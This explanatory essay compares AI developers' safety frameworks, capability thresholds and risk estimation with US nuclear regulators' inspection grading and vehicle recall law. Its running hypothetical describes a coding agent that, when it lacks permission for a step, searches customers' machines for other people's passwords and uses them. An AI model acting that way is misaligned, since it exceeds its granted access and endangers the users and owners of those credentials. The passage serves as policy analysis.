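# Rule breaches, thresholds and risk significance in AI developers' safety frameworks

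## How a broken rule differs from a serious risk

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside human control. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since attached legal duties to the frameworks or to incidents involving the models. Under the frameworks and the laws, particular duties apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability, a company breaks a commitment, a customer breaks the usage policy (the developer's rules for customers' use of its models), or an incident of a listed kind occurs. These events may not be the ones that add most to the risk of serious harm.

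Two events at an imaginary company show how a broken rule differs from a serious risk. The company has promised in its framework to test, within thirty days of each major update, how much the updated model could help someone break into computer networks. The team finishes the test on day thirty-three, which breaks a published commitment, but finds the model no more useful to an intruder than the old version. The company also has a coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on customers' machines without step-by-step instructions. In the same month, an engineer notices that when the agent lacks permission for a step, it searches the machine for other people's passwords and uses them. This breaks no rule, because neither the framework nor any law covers it and the usage policy binds only customers.

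Most people would want the company's engineers to stop their other work and deal with the passwords. If the company's procedures start only when a rule is broken, the engineers will write up the late test instead.

### What each trigger needs someone to know

A compliance trigger is a rule that imposes a duty because someone broke a requirement, commitment or policy. Applying it requires the text of the rule and a record of what people did, which here means a promised date and an actual date. Its main attraction is that two people with the same documents will usually agree on whether it applies, without having to guess about the future. They will disagree where the text is vague.

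An outcome trigger imposes a duty because a defined event or harm occurred, whether or not anyone broke a rule. For example, the US state laws on advanced AI require developers to report a "critical safety incident", a term each law defines separately. Somebody has to observe the event and often work out what caused it, which can take much longer. If the defined event is a harm, the duty begins only after the harm has occurred. The password habit would not activate this kind of trigger until it had hurt somebody.

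A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model must receive stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse or misbehaviour less likely or less harmful, such as a filter, a monitor or a limit on who gets access. To apply a threshold, testers measure what the model can do and then judge whether their tests drew out its full ability, which is difficult.

Risk significance means how much an event or condition adds to the probability or severity of serious harm. A rule could use it as a trigger, but it isn't one in itself. Nobody can observe it directly, so people have to estimate it, mostly from things that could have happened but didn't.

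### Risk as probability and consequence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, defined risk in a 1999 white paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation*, by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. These questions include the traditional definition of risk as probability times consequences. *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, an NRC page for the public, gives the example of a large meteor striking your house, which would be devastating but is so improbable that the risk is low. The risk from falling off a unicycle is also low because the falls, though frequent, are minor.

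Suppose, using invented numbers, that a break-in made possible by the imaginary company's models costs the victims $10 million. While the test was overdue, the chance that the updated model had some unnoticed new ability, and that an intruder used it, was 1 in 100,000 per day as far as anyone could tell. Over three days, the expected harm was 3 × 0.00001 × $10 million, or $300. Suppose the password habit had a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of leading to a break-in of the same size, and lasted thirty days before the engineer noticed. Its expected harm was 30 × 0.001 × $10 million, or $300,000. The password habit broke no rule but carried a thousand times the risk of the overdue test, because its exposure time, meaning how long the degraded condition lasted, was ten times as long and its daily probability was a hundred times as high.

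The expected harm from the late test could have been higher. If the update had been a large step up in ability, the daily chance of harm might have been 1 in 500, and the same three-day delay would have carried $60,000 of expected harm. The rule, the deadline and the length of the delay are the same in both cases. The difference comes from how capable the model might have been, which can't be determined from the length of the delay.

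The risk estimate concerns what people could reasonably believe during those three days, so the clean test result that came afterwards doesn't reduce it to zero, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely still took a risk. Multiplying probability by severity also gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths as for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death. Many people who worry about catastrophes would refuse to treat those alike, so it helps to show the probability and the severity as well as their product.

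Calling an event "significant" or "not significant" also requires choosing a limit, because risk is a matter of degree. The NRC's glossary entry *Risk significant* uses the term for a component or accident sequence whose contribution to a facility's risk exceeds a predetermined limit. The NRC has set limits for reactors, where its staff grade inspection findings on a colour scale. AI developers have no common equivalent.

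### Risk-based and risk-informed decisions

If the company had such estimates, it could use them to make either a risk-based or a risk-informed decision. The NRC warns that people often confuse these terms. A risk-based decision relies solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, while a risk-informed decision also considers other relevant information.

In the 1999 white paper, the NRC commissioners declined to endorse risk-based regulation. One reason they gave was that assessors may overlook possible accidents, which the calculated risk then leaves out. They were writing about reactors, which have fixed designs and long operating records. Estimates of how often strangers will misuse a new AI model rest on far less evidence, so the argument against relying on the calculated risk alone is stronger for AI.

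With a risk-based approach to the late test, the company calculates the $300 and takes no further action, while with a risk-informed approach someone also asks why the test was late. If it was the third late test that year, the testing team may no longer be able to keep up with the pace of updates, which would matter much more than a three-day delay.

Judging the risk of a breach separately doesn't excuse the breach. The commissioners wanted inspectors to put results ahead of process, and to ask whether a pump works before asking whether the maintenance technician was trained. They added that this didn't change the duty to comply or the enforcement against those who don't.

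### Breach and risk side by side

Since breach and risk can vary independently, any event falls into one of four boxes.

| | Risk significant | Not risk significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule broken** | The company skips a promised test and releases a model that gives intruders real help | The company finishes a promised test three days late, on a model little different from the last |
| **No rule broken** | A coding agent uses other people's passwords, and no rule mentions it | A model gets the date of a battle wrong |

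If rule writers do their work well, the rules cover the dangerous events and few others, so most events land in the top left or bottom right box. The other two boxes hold the mistakes: harmless breaches and dangers that no rule covers. Rule writers often build in a margin so that people must act well before the danger point. Some harmless breaches result from that margin, and a clean result on a late test doesn't prove that the deadline was unreasonable. Dangers that no rule covers are worse and harder to defend, because if a company requires action only when a rule is broken, nobody there has a duty to respond to them.

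There is also a decent argument for punishing breaches regardless of risk. The company usually has the information needed to estimate the risk and benefits from a low estimate. A commitment does little to constrain a company that may set it aside whenever it judges the danger small. This argument supports keeping compliance triggers, but it doesn't help with the passwords.

### What the frameworks contain

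METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the first safety framework to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published documents that METR did not count.

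The situation in 2026 is similar. In July, the Future of Life Institute published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel graded nine leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller versions of their frameworks. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published framework, and the institute urged Mistral to produce one.

Developers' safety frameworks vary, but they have a common core. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described it in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that more than thirty governments and international bodies advise on. Developers describe tests meant to bring out everything a model can do, set capability thresholds, and list security measures to stop outsiders stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also name possible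 responses to a bad assessment, from restricting access to pausing development. The frameworks mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

A company that considers only a fixed list of dangers can miss one that isn't on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the work that would find a password habit before a customer did. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than it has promised.

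Several of these commitments are now legal duties. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics and comply with it. New York has passed similar duties, and its incident-reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting*, take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026 and added yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The state's framework duty starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the European Union, providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.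 They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework.

The American laws target "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does over a billion dollars of damage. The definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm but describes its probability only as "foreseeable and material".

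### Capability thresholds stand in for risk

Capability thresholds don't fit either side of the fourfold table. When a model crosses one, neither the model nor its developer has broken a rule. The model is more capable than earlier ones, so it now requires stronger safeguards. The developer commits a breach only if it goes ahead without them.

Crossing a capability threshold does not show how much risk a model poses. For example, a company might have two copies of a model that could seriously help an intruder. Fifty employees use one copy, behind monitors that flag suspicious requests, while anyone can download the other. Both copies are above the threshold, but their residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after counting the safeguards, is very different. A weaker model just below the threshold, released without safeguards, could easily be more dangerous than the monitored copy.

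Developers sometimes add safeguards without knowing whether a model has the dangerous ability that concerns them. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means that a decision to add safeguards may reflect uncertainty about what a model can do rather than an estimate of how likely an attack is.

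Companies still have good reason to use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk, because they can test what a model can do before releasing it, but not how many people will try to misuse it or how many would have succeeded without it. However, Bengio and colleagues found that in many cases frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. The level of risk a company will accept is therefore often implicit, and outsiders have to infer it from what the company does, such as restricting access, adding monitoring or delaying a release.

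Suppose a company restricts a model once it can complete a certain set of laboratory planning tasks. An outsider can infer that the company thought unrestricted release too risky, but not whether "too risky" meant a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster per year or one in a million. Two companies could use the same threshold while tolerating very different levels of risk. The threshold may be well placed, but outsiders have no way to check.

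Stelling and colleagues describe how a company could tie its rules to risk. It would state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It would then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, and explain why meeting the standard keeps residual risk below the stated limit. All twelve companies scored under 25% on defining the limit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still advising Anthropic, the developer with the highest overall grade, to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. That advice is reasonable but hard to follow, since Bengio and colleagues had found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk levels or linking capabilities to them.

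## How the US nuclear regulator grades inspection findings

NRC inspectors regularly find faults at American nuclear plants, from calculation errors that affect no equipment to failures that leave a reactor without a pump it would need in an accident. Since 2000 the agency has sorted them with the Significance Determination Process, which estimates how much a failing by the company licensed to run the plant (the licensee) added to the risk of a serious accident. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, recalled that people saw the previous scheme as inconsistent and highly subjective.

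The NRC's current rules, in its *Significance Determination Process* (2026), took effect on May 18, 2026. An inspector establishes that the licensee performed badly, drops the matter if it is minor, and otherwise estimates how much risk it added. The added risk determines the finding's colour, which largely determines what the NRC does next.

### Deficient performance

Under the NRC's *Issue Screening Directions* (2026), an inspector first asks whether the problem resulted from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or a standard, and whether the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause and so should have prevented the problem. If both answers are yes, the NRC calls the failure a performance deficiency.

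The standard can be a law, a standard the licensee adopted voluntarily, or an industry standard it intended to meet. By this test, breaking a promise in a voluntary safety framework would qualify, provided the AI developer could have kept it.

The NRC distinguishes a deficiency from the damage it causes. If a pump fails because its maintenance procedure was inadequate, the procedure is the deficiency and the broken pump is a "degraded condition". Inspectors have to connect the two, but they need only a reasonable judgement that the deficiency contributed significantly to the condition. They don't have to wait for the licensee's full root-cause study, which could take months.

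According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), a licensee can perform deficiently without violating any regulation, such as by falling short of its own voluntary standard. It can also violate a regulation without performing deficiently, for example because of a defect it could not have foreseen.

### Screening out minor issues

The inspector then asks whether the deficiency is "more than minor". A minor deficiency gets no colour and doesn't count as a finding, although the licensee still has to fix it. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest criteria, gives two examples in which a safety system could still do its job despite a deficiency. The deficiency is minor if the system needed no repair, temporary measure or new analysis to do its job, and a Green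 finding if the licensee needed one of these.

The NRC also sometimes uses a rough estimate of risk to decide how much effort to put into establishing whether a licensee broke a rule. A plant's licensing documents may be decades old and ambiguous, and working out what they require can take a lot of staff time. If an issue could be no worse than Green even if it proved to be a violation, and resolving it would take more effort than it is worth, inspectors document it and stop without deciding whether a rule was broken. Managers have to consider doing this once headquarters staff have spent 16 hours on an issue.

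### Estimating the added risk

For reactor safety, the main measure is core damage frequency, the number of accidents per year that analysts expect to damage the reactor's fuel. They calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of the plant that combines the chance of a triggering event, such as losing outside power, with the chances that equipment and people then fail to control it. The NRC grades a finding by how much the problem raises this frequency above the reactor's own baseline, which already allows for routine maintenance and random breakdowns.

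Exposure time enters as a fraction of the year. If a degraded condition lasted for a fraction *f* of the year, the new annual frequency is a weighted average:

new annual frequency = *f* × frequency while degraded + (1 − *f*) × baseline frequency

Subtracting the baseline gives the quantity that the NRC grades:

increase = *f* × (frequency while degraded − baseline frequency)

Analysts also estimate the increase in large early release frequency, which is how often accidents are expected to release a lot of radioactive material into the environment before people nearby can evacuate. The limits for this increase are ten times as strict.

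| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | Significance and effect on safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in a million | Up to 1 in 10 million | Very low; safety objectives fully met |
| White | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 10 million, up to 1 in a million | Low; minimal reduction in margin |
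| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Moderate; significant reduction in margin |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 | High; possibly an unacceptable loss of margin |

Each limit is ten times the one below it. The NRC spaced them this widely partly so that some disagreement about assumptions wouldn't change a finding's colour, although it still can when the finding is near a limit. Even a Red finding doesn't necessarily mean the public was in undue danger, since enough safety margin may remain.

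If deficient performance causes an actual event, such as an emergency shutdown, analysts treat the event as certain and estimate how likely it was to lead to core damage, given which equipment worked and which didn't. They then subtract the baseline probability. A plant that got through the event unharmed can therefore still get a bad grade.

The NRC tells analysts to make their assumptions as realistic as practicable, and not to lean towards caution just because they are uncertain. It also expects them to explain the assumptions that most affect the result, so that engineers who know the plant can challenge those assumptions. Even an experienced senior inspector needs 18 to 24 months of training to begin analysing risk independently.

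The NRC uses this calculation in only three of the seven areas it inspects. In the others, which include emergency planning and security, staff follow set decision procedures. The NRC also has a separate method for grading by judgement.

### An illustration: one pump, three grades

Suppose a licensee leaves a bearing check out of its maintenance procedure and a backup cooling pump fails as a result. While the pump is out of service, the core damage frequency is 6 in 100,000 per year above the baseline (an invented figure).

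| Time out of service | Calculation | Increase in annual core damage frequency | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3/365 × 6 in 100,000 | About 5 in 10 million | Green |
| 30 days | 30/365 × 6 in 100,000 | About 5 in a million | White |
| 120 days | 120/365 × 6 in 100,000 | About 2 in 100,000 | Yellow |

Each case involves the same breach, in which someone left one check out of a procedure. The finding changes from Green to White after about six days without the pump, and from White to Yellow after about 61. This pump could not produce a Red finding by this calculation, because a full year without it would add only 6 in 100,000 to the risk.

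Much of the difference may be luck, since one licensee happens to test the pump on day three and another has no test due until day 120. The NRC is trying to measure added risk, and people living near the second plant bore forty times as much of it. The result does seem unfair as a judgement on the people who wrote the procedure.

### From the colour to the response

Inspectors can grade a finding Green themselves using screening questions. If it doesn't screen as Green, a panel of NRC managers reviews the evidence and chooses a preliminary colour. The licensee can respond in writing or at a public conference before the panel makes its final decision, and can appeal that decision under certain conditions. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem.

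Usually the licensee has already repaired the pump, and the NRC is deciding how closely to watch the plant from then on. Grading would be far too slow if the pump stayed broken in the meantime. Separating the grading from the repair also lets the agency accept more uncertainty than it would in a licensing decision that might affect the plant for decades.

The NRC insists that it decides the grade itself and does not negotiate it. It also keeps its own risk models of the plants. In remarks published by Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), an NRC commissioner opposed a suggestion that the agency drop these models and rely on the licensees' versions, which might contain flaws. Grading findings itself and keeping its own models partly address the worry that a company will underestimate the risk of its own breach, although the NRC still needs information from the licensee.

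After a Green finding, the licensee fixes the problem through its corrective action programme, the plant's system for logging faults and tracking repairs. If the licensee broke a rule, the NRC normally records the violation without issuing a formal notice. The NRC normally does issue a formal notice for a violation tied to a White, Yellow or Red finding, and the licensee usually has to reply in writing.

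The NRC also uses the colour in its Action Matrix, a table that sets the level of oversight for the whole plant. The table combines findings with performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. As a plant moves across the columns, the NRC adds inspections and meetings with the licensee, and may eventually issue orders.

One weakness of the process is that a violation graded Green normally brings no formal notice, however many times the licensee repeats it, according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Enforcement* (2020). That would be a poor rule for the imaginary AI company with its third late test of the year. The NRC partly makes up for this by labelling findings with the organisational weakness behind them and looking for weaknesses that recur across a plant.

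### What gets no colour

Suppose the cooling pump had been out for 120 days because of a hidden manufacturing flaw that nobody at the plant could have detected. The added risk would still be 2 in 100,000, but the NRC would issue no finding, rather than a Yellow one, because nobody performed deficiently. The NRC regards such failures as part of the baseline risk of running a large, complicated plant.

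Other parts of the agency can still respond by opening a generic safety issue, writing a new regulation, or using the backfit process, through which the NRC considers new requirements for existing plants. The NRC's Enforcement Policy (2020) presumes that compliance gives adequate protection, but if new information reveals an unforeseen hazard, the NRC can order licensees to do more than the existing rules require.

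If no requirement or company standard covered the coding agent's use of other people's passwords, an NRC-style inspector could not call it a performance deficiency, however dangerous it was. The inspector would have to raise it with managers as a possible reason for a new requirement.

A violation without a performance deficiency also falls outside the process. The NRC handles such violations under its Enforcement Policy, and can assign a severity level or decide not to penalise the licensee.

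The focus on performance also affects how the NRC grades overlapping failures. Suppose deficient maintenance disables one pump while a second is out for planned work and a third has broken down at random. Analysts grading the finding count only the first pump as degraded and assume the other two had their usual chance of being available. This is fair to the licensee, since the other outages weren't its fault, but the colour doesn't show how dangerous the plant was with all three pumps out.

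The NRC also assesses risk outside its colour-coded inspection findings. When deciding whether to send a special inspection team after an event, staff consider all the degraded conditions together, whatever caused them. The agency's Accident Sequence Precursor programme identifies events that could have been steps towards a serious accident. As King describes it, a precursor is either degraded or unavailable equipment without a triggering event, or a triggering event such as a loss of outside power, with or without equipment failures. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone performed badly, so it can cover dangerous conditions that never get a colour.

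### Wilful violations and obstruction

The NRC still uses an older system, called traditional enforcement, for violations that are wilful, may interfere with its oversight, or cause actual harm, such as a radiation overexposure or core damage. This system has four severity levels, with level I the most serious, and the NRC can impose fines under it. The NRC treats Green as roughly equivalent to level IV, White to III, Yellow to II and Red to I, but it doesn't calculate core damage frequency to assign severity levels.

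Suppose a technician skips a pump test and signs the form saying it was done. If the pump works, the missed test may have added almost nothing to the risk. But inspectors can't watch every test, so they rely on the forms, and someone who fakes one may have faked others. A risk model of pumps and valves doesn't capture that possibility. The NRC says that wilfulness and interference with its work don't lend themselves to risk analysis, and that it needs penalties to deter them.

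The NRC takes a similar view of honest mistakes in the statistics that plants report. It judges a mistake by whether it prevented or delayed the NRC's response, so two errors of the same size can bring different penalties. An error that hides a crossed threshold is more serious than one that would not have changed the response.

When one event involves both a traditional violation and an underlying deficiency, inspectors separate the two. By default, they pursue only the violation if the deficiency would be minor or Green. If the deficiency might be worse, senior managers decide whether to pursue one or both. Only the agency's lawyers can determine that a violation was wilful, using facts that its investigators gathered.

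### Why a low grade doesn't excuse a breach

The 2026 manual keeps the full duty to comply that the commissioners insisted on in 1999, so licensees have to correct Green findings and minor violations as well as serious ones. If a licensee doesn't restore compliance within a reasonable time, the NRC can issue the formal notice that it would otherwise withhold. The agency can choose to let a plant keep running during a low-risk violation, but the requirement still applies.

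Following the rules also keeps the risk grades accurate. When analysts find that three days without a pump added 5 in 10 million to the core damage frequency, they assume that the rest of the plant is in its normal condition. That condition depends on the licensee following all the other rules. If licensees treated Green as permission to ignore small breaches, the assumption would become false and the next Green grade would understate the risk.

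### Davis-Besse: a risk estimate that left out the danger

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is an example of how a risk calculation can leave out the actual problem. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of Davis-Besse and similar reactors about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the vessel head, the reactor's steel lid. It wanted the plants most susceptible to cracking to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown planned for the following spring.

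NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. FirstEnergy argued, partly from risk calculations, that the plant could safely run longer, and the NRC let it continue until February 16, 2002. In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the head. In that spot, only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's high-pressure coolant.

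The NRC's inspector general reviewed the decision in December 2002 and concluded that a desire to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had largely driven the delay. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the NRC's risk estimate was flawed and too low. Its consultants said this was mainly because the estimate left out corrosion in the head. The auditors also found that even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted. Staff had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so they used guidance for licence changes, which they did not always follow.

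The calculation left out the corrosion, the kind of omission the NRC commissioners had warned about in 1999. A more complete model would have helped with that. But the NRC also allowed the delay even though its staff had already estimated that the risk was too high.

The decision to delay the inspection was separate from the Significance Determination Process. The NRC used that process after workers had found the cavity, and graded the finding Red in 2003. Finding the corrosion required inspecting the reactor head. A better colour scale would not have revealed it, because analysts had no condition to assess until someone found it.

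### Pilgrim: three White findings

Three White findings, with no Yellow or Red, put the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts in the fourth column of the NRC's Action Matrix in September 2015, and it stayed there until 2019. When inspectors looked more closely, they found much larger problems. The commissioner whose remarks appeared in Nuclear Plant Journal called Pilgrim a textbook example of the value of White findings.

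The commissioner was arguing against proposals to give White findings less weight, under which Pilgrim would not have reached even the second column. Pilgrim is a single case chosen by someone arguing for one side, so it doesn't show how often White findings are followed by nothing more serious, which anyone setting the threshold would want to know.

The core damage figure measures the risk from the condition that inspectors found, but not how much more likely the finding makes other problems. A broken pump may add little risk by itself but still be good evidence that the maintenance department is struggling. The NRC can act on that evidence by combining several findings through the Action Matrix, but only if inspectors record the findings and managers keep the thresholds low enough for them to count.

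### The 2026 reforms

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants while still responding to credible risks. King presented the staff's main proposals in February 2026, and the commissioners approved them with changes on March 25. Together with earlier and related changes, the proposals would cut annual inspection hours at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245.

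King's case rests on a long improvement in the plants' records:

- The yearly number of accident precursors fell by about 60% over 25 years.
- Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have run at about half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise.
- Findings worse than Green have averaged about 70% fewer per year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014.

Findings fell partly because the NRC changed some of its security thresholds, but King attributes much of the fall to plant modifications that made any given equipment failure less dangerous. The precursor and shutdown figures are better evidence because they depend less on what an inspector chooses to write down. King also admits that nobody can work out from these trends exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

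Commissioner Weaver added that equipment installed after the 2011 Fukushima accident had helped lower the plants' risk, and agreed that better performance justified less oversight (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, similarly said that the changes would let the agency and industry "focus on what matters most today" (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026).

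The staff also changed the line between minor and Green findings. Inspectors had been asking, among other things, whether an issue could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". The NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* says that nobody had defined such phrases and that inspectors with similar training read them differently. Inspectors could give a calculation error that affected nothing the same Green grade as a failing that disabled equipment. The number of Green findings had also varied widely between regional offices, and the gap was largest in 2013.

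Under the new approach, a deficiency generally must have an actual impact to count as more than minor. One that causes an unplanned shutdown counts, but one that might make the plant less reliable in future is normally minor. For safety equipment, the staff check whether the equipment became inoperable or unavailable, so a loss of margin that leaves it working is normally minor too.

This makes the bottom of the scale more like an outcome trigger. Inspectors will probably agree more often, because it is easier to establish that a plant shut down than that it might have shut down. But the NRC gets that consistency by giving less weight to events that could have happened but didn't.

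The staff allowed some exceptions. With agreement from headquarters, inspectors can still record an issue that is novel, keeps recurring without effective correction, or removes a large part of a safety margin. They can also list important corrective action documents in their reports so later inspectors can check the repairs. But staff who want to screen an issue differently from the published criteria now need a review board and a director's approval.

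The May changes did not alter how the NRC evaluates potential White, Yellow and Red findings. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), issued in August, did so for workers' radiation protection. A "substantial potential for overexposure" and a compromised ability to measure workers' doses were each a threshold for a finding worse than Green. Under the notice, they show only that a deficiency is more than minor.

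### Objections to the reforms

Every commissioner who published an objection voted for the package. In *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell supported the new screening criteria but disputed the impression that inspection hours had stayed about level since 2000. Hours peaked at nearly 2,400 per site between 2007 and 2012 and then fell, so the new cuts follow earlier ones.

Crowell was more concerned about the staff's proposal to end the routine team inspection, held every two years, of how well each plant finds and fixes its own problems. The staff pointed out that the wider procedure had produced 972 findings in ten years, of which 12 were White, and that none of the 12 came from the team inspections. Crowell thought this overlooked the purpose of the inspection, which is to check that the licensee's own system works before faults become serious. The new screening criteria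 make that check more important, since faults that inspectors used to record as Green may now appear only in the licensee's corrective action programme.

Marzano (2026) similarly argued, in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, that most findings from engineering inspections are Green because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing rather than equipment that has already failed. If the NRC values inspections by the colours of their findings, it will undervalue those that catch problems early. Marzano warned that making several cuts at once might make a proactive process reactive.

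There was also resistance within the staff. The official who signed for the NRC's Region III, which oversees plants in the Midwest, declined to concur with the paper. King's own list of drawbacks includes missed hidden defects and delays in spotting the early signs of declining safety. The staff also proposed spending fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion, the mechanism that damaged Davis-Besse. A lack of reported problems should not be very reassuring in this area, though the reduction may be reasonable after two decades of better practice.

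In their final instructions (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*), the commissioners kept the team inspection that Crowell and Marzano wanted to save. It will take place every three years, with two fewer people, and cover only the corrective action programme. They also went further than the staff had asked on engineering, changing the proposed annual team inspection to one every three years.

That second change weakens the staff's case that the reforms would still give early warning of trouble, because the first safeguard they listed was an annual engineering inspection. They also listed the continued presence of resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time and will now take on more tasks. The NRC reported that seven resident offices had fallen below 90% staffing in 2025, although this was an improvement on earlier years. Crowell (2026) told Congress in April that the agency's staff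 were under orders to do more with less, and called the situation unsustainable.

Nobody can yet say whether the reforms have made the NRC miss anything important. The main review of their effects is due in December 2028, and the commissioners told staff that they could readjust the inspections if safety performance declined significantly. Crowell had wanted a note by the end of 2026 that named the indicators staff would watch and gave examples of results that would show the changes were doing harm. The commissioners' instructions did not include that deadline.

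## How US vehicle recalls treat defects and broken standards

When a reactor pump fails because of a hidden manufacturing flaw, the NRC issues no finding, since nobody at the plant performed deficiently. Under US vehicle law, by contrast, a manufacturer must recall a car whose brakes have a dangerous hidden flaw, even if nobody at the company could have foreseen it. The manufacturer notifies owners and fixes the vehicles for free. This doesn't always require a trip to the dealer, and Tesla has carried out several recalls by sending new software over the air.

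### Two grounds for a recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) administers the recall law. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a vehicle is subject to recall if it has a safety-related defect or fails to meet a federal safety standard that applies to it. In either case, the manufacturer must announce the problem and, under the Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, fix it.

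Breaking a federal standard is a compliance trigger for a recall. The standards cover details as small as the lettering on warning lights, and an engineer can check a car against them. A vehicle that meets every standard can still need a recall for a safety defect, but engineers have no comparable text for judging defects. In the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023), Congress defined safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them, but gave no number for what is unreasonable.

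NHTSA has recently examined Tesla's robotaxis both for compliance with standards and for a possible defect. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is an audit, opened the same day, of how Tesla had certified that the cars met all applicable standards. Nobody had alleged a crash. In October, the agency began evaluating a defect petition from a member of the public, who alleged that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries either.

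The US has no federal standards yet for how automated cars behave on the road. Stillman reported in July 2026, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, that NHTSA hoped to finish some before the end of President Trump's term. The agency's head wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. In the meantime, NHTSA relies on its recall and enforcement powers. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had recently recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed.

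The drawback of this flexibility is that NHTSA has to judge how much risk is too much. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a feature, present in about 2.59 million Teslas, that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The incidents were mostly low-speed bumps into parked cars, garage doors and gates, with no reported injuries. The agency cited their low frequency and severity, along with Tesla's software fixes, but said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In July it closed another investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, because of a "low demonstrated hazard", according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

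A manufacturer that breaks a standard can't count on the same leniency. *Recall 24V051000* records that Tesla recalled about 2.2 million vehicles in early 2024 because the brake, parking and antilock warning lights used the wrong font size. The stated danger was that small lettering could be hard to read. Another recall covered 25 cars. Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that all of them had installed corrected software by September 17, 2024, so Tesla didn't have to write to the owners, but the episode still counted as a recall.

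### When a breach is "inconsequential"

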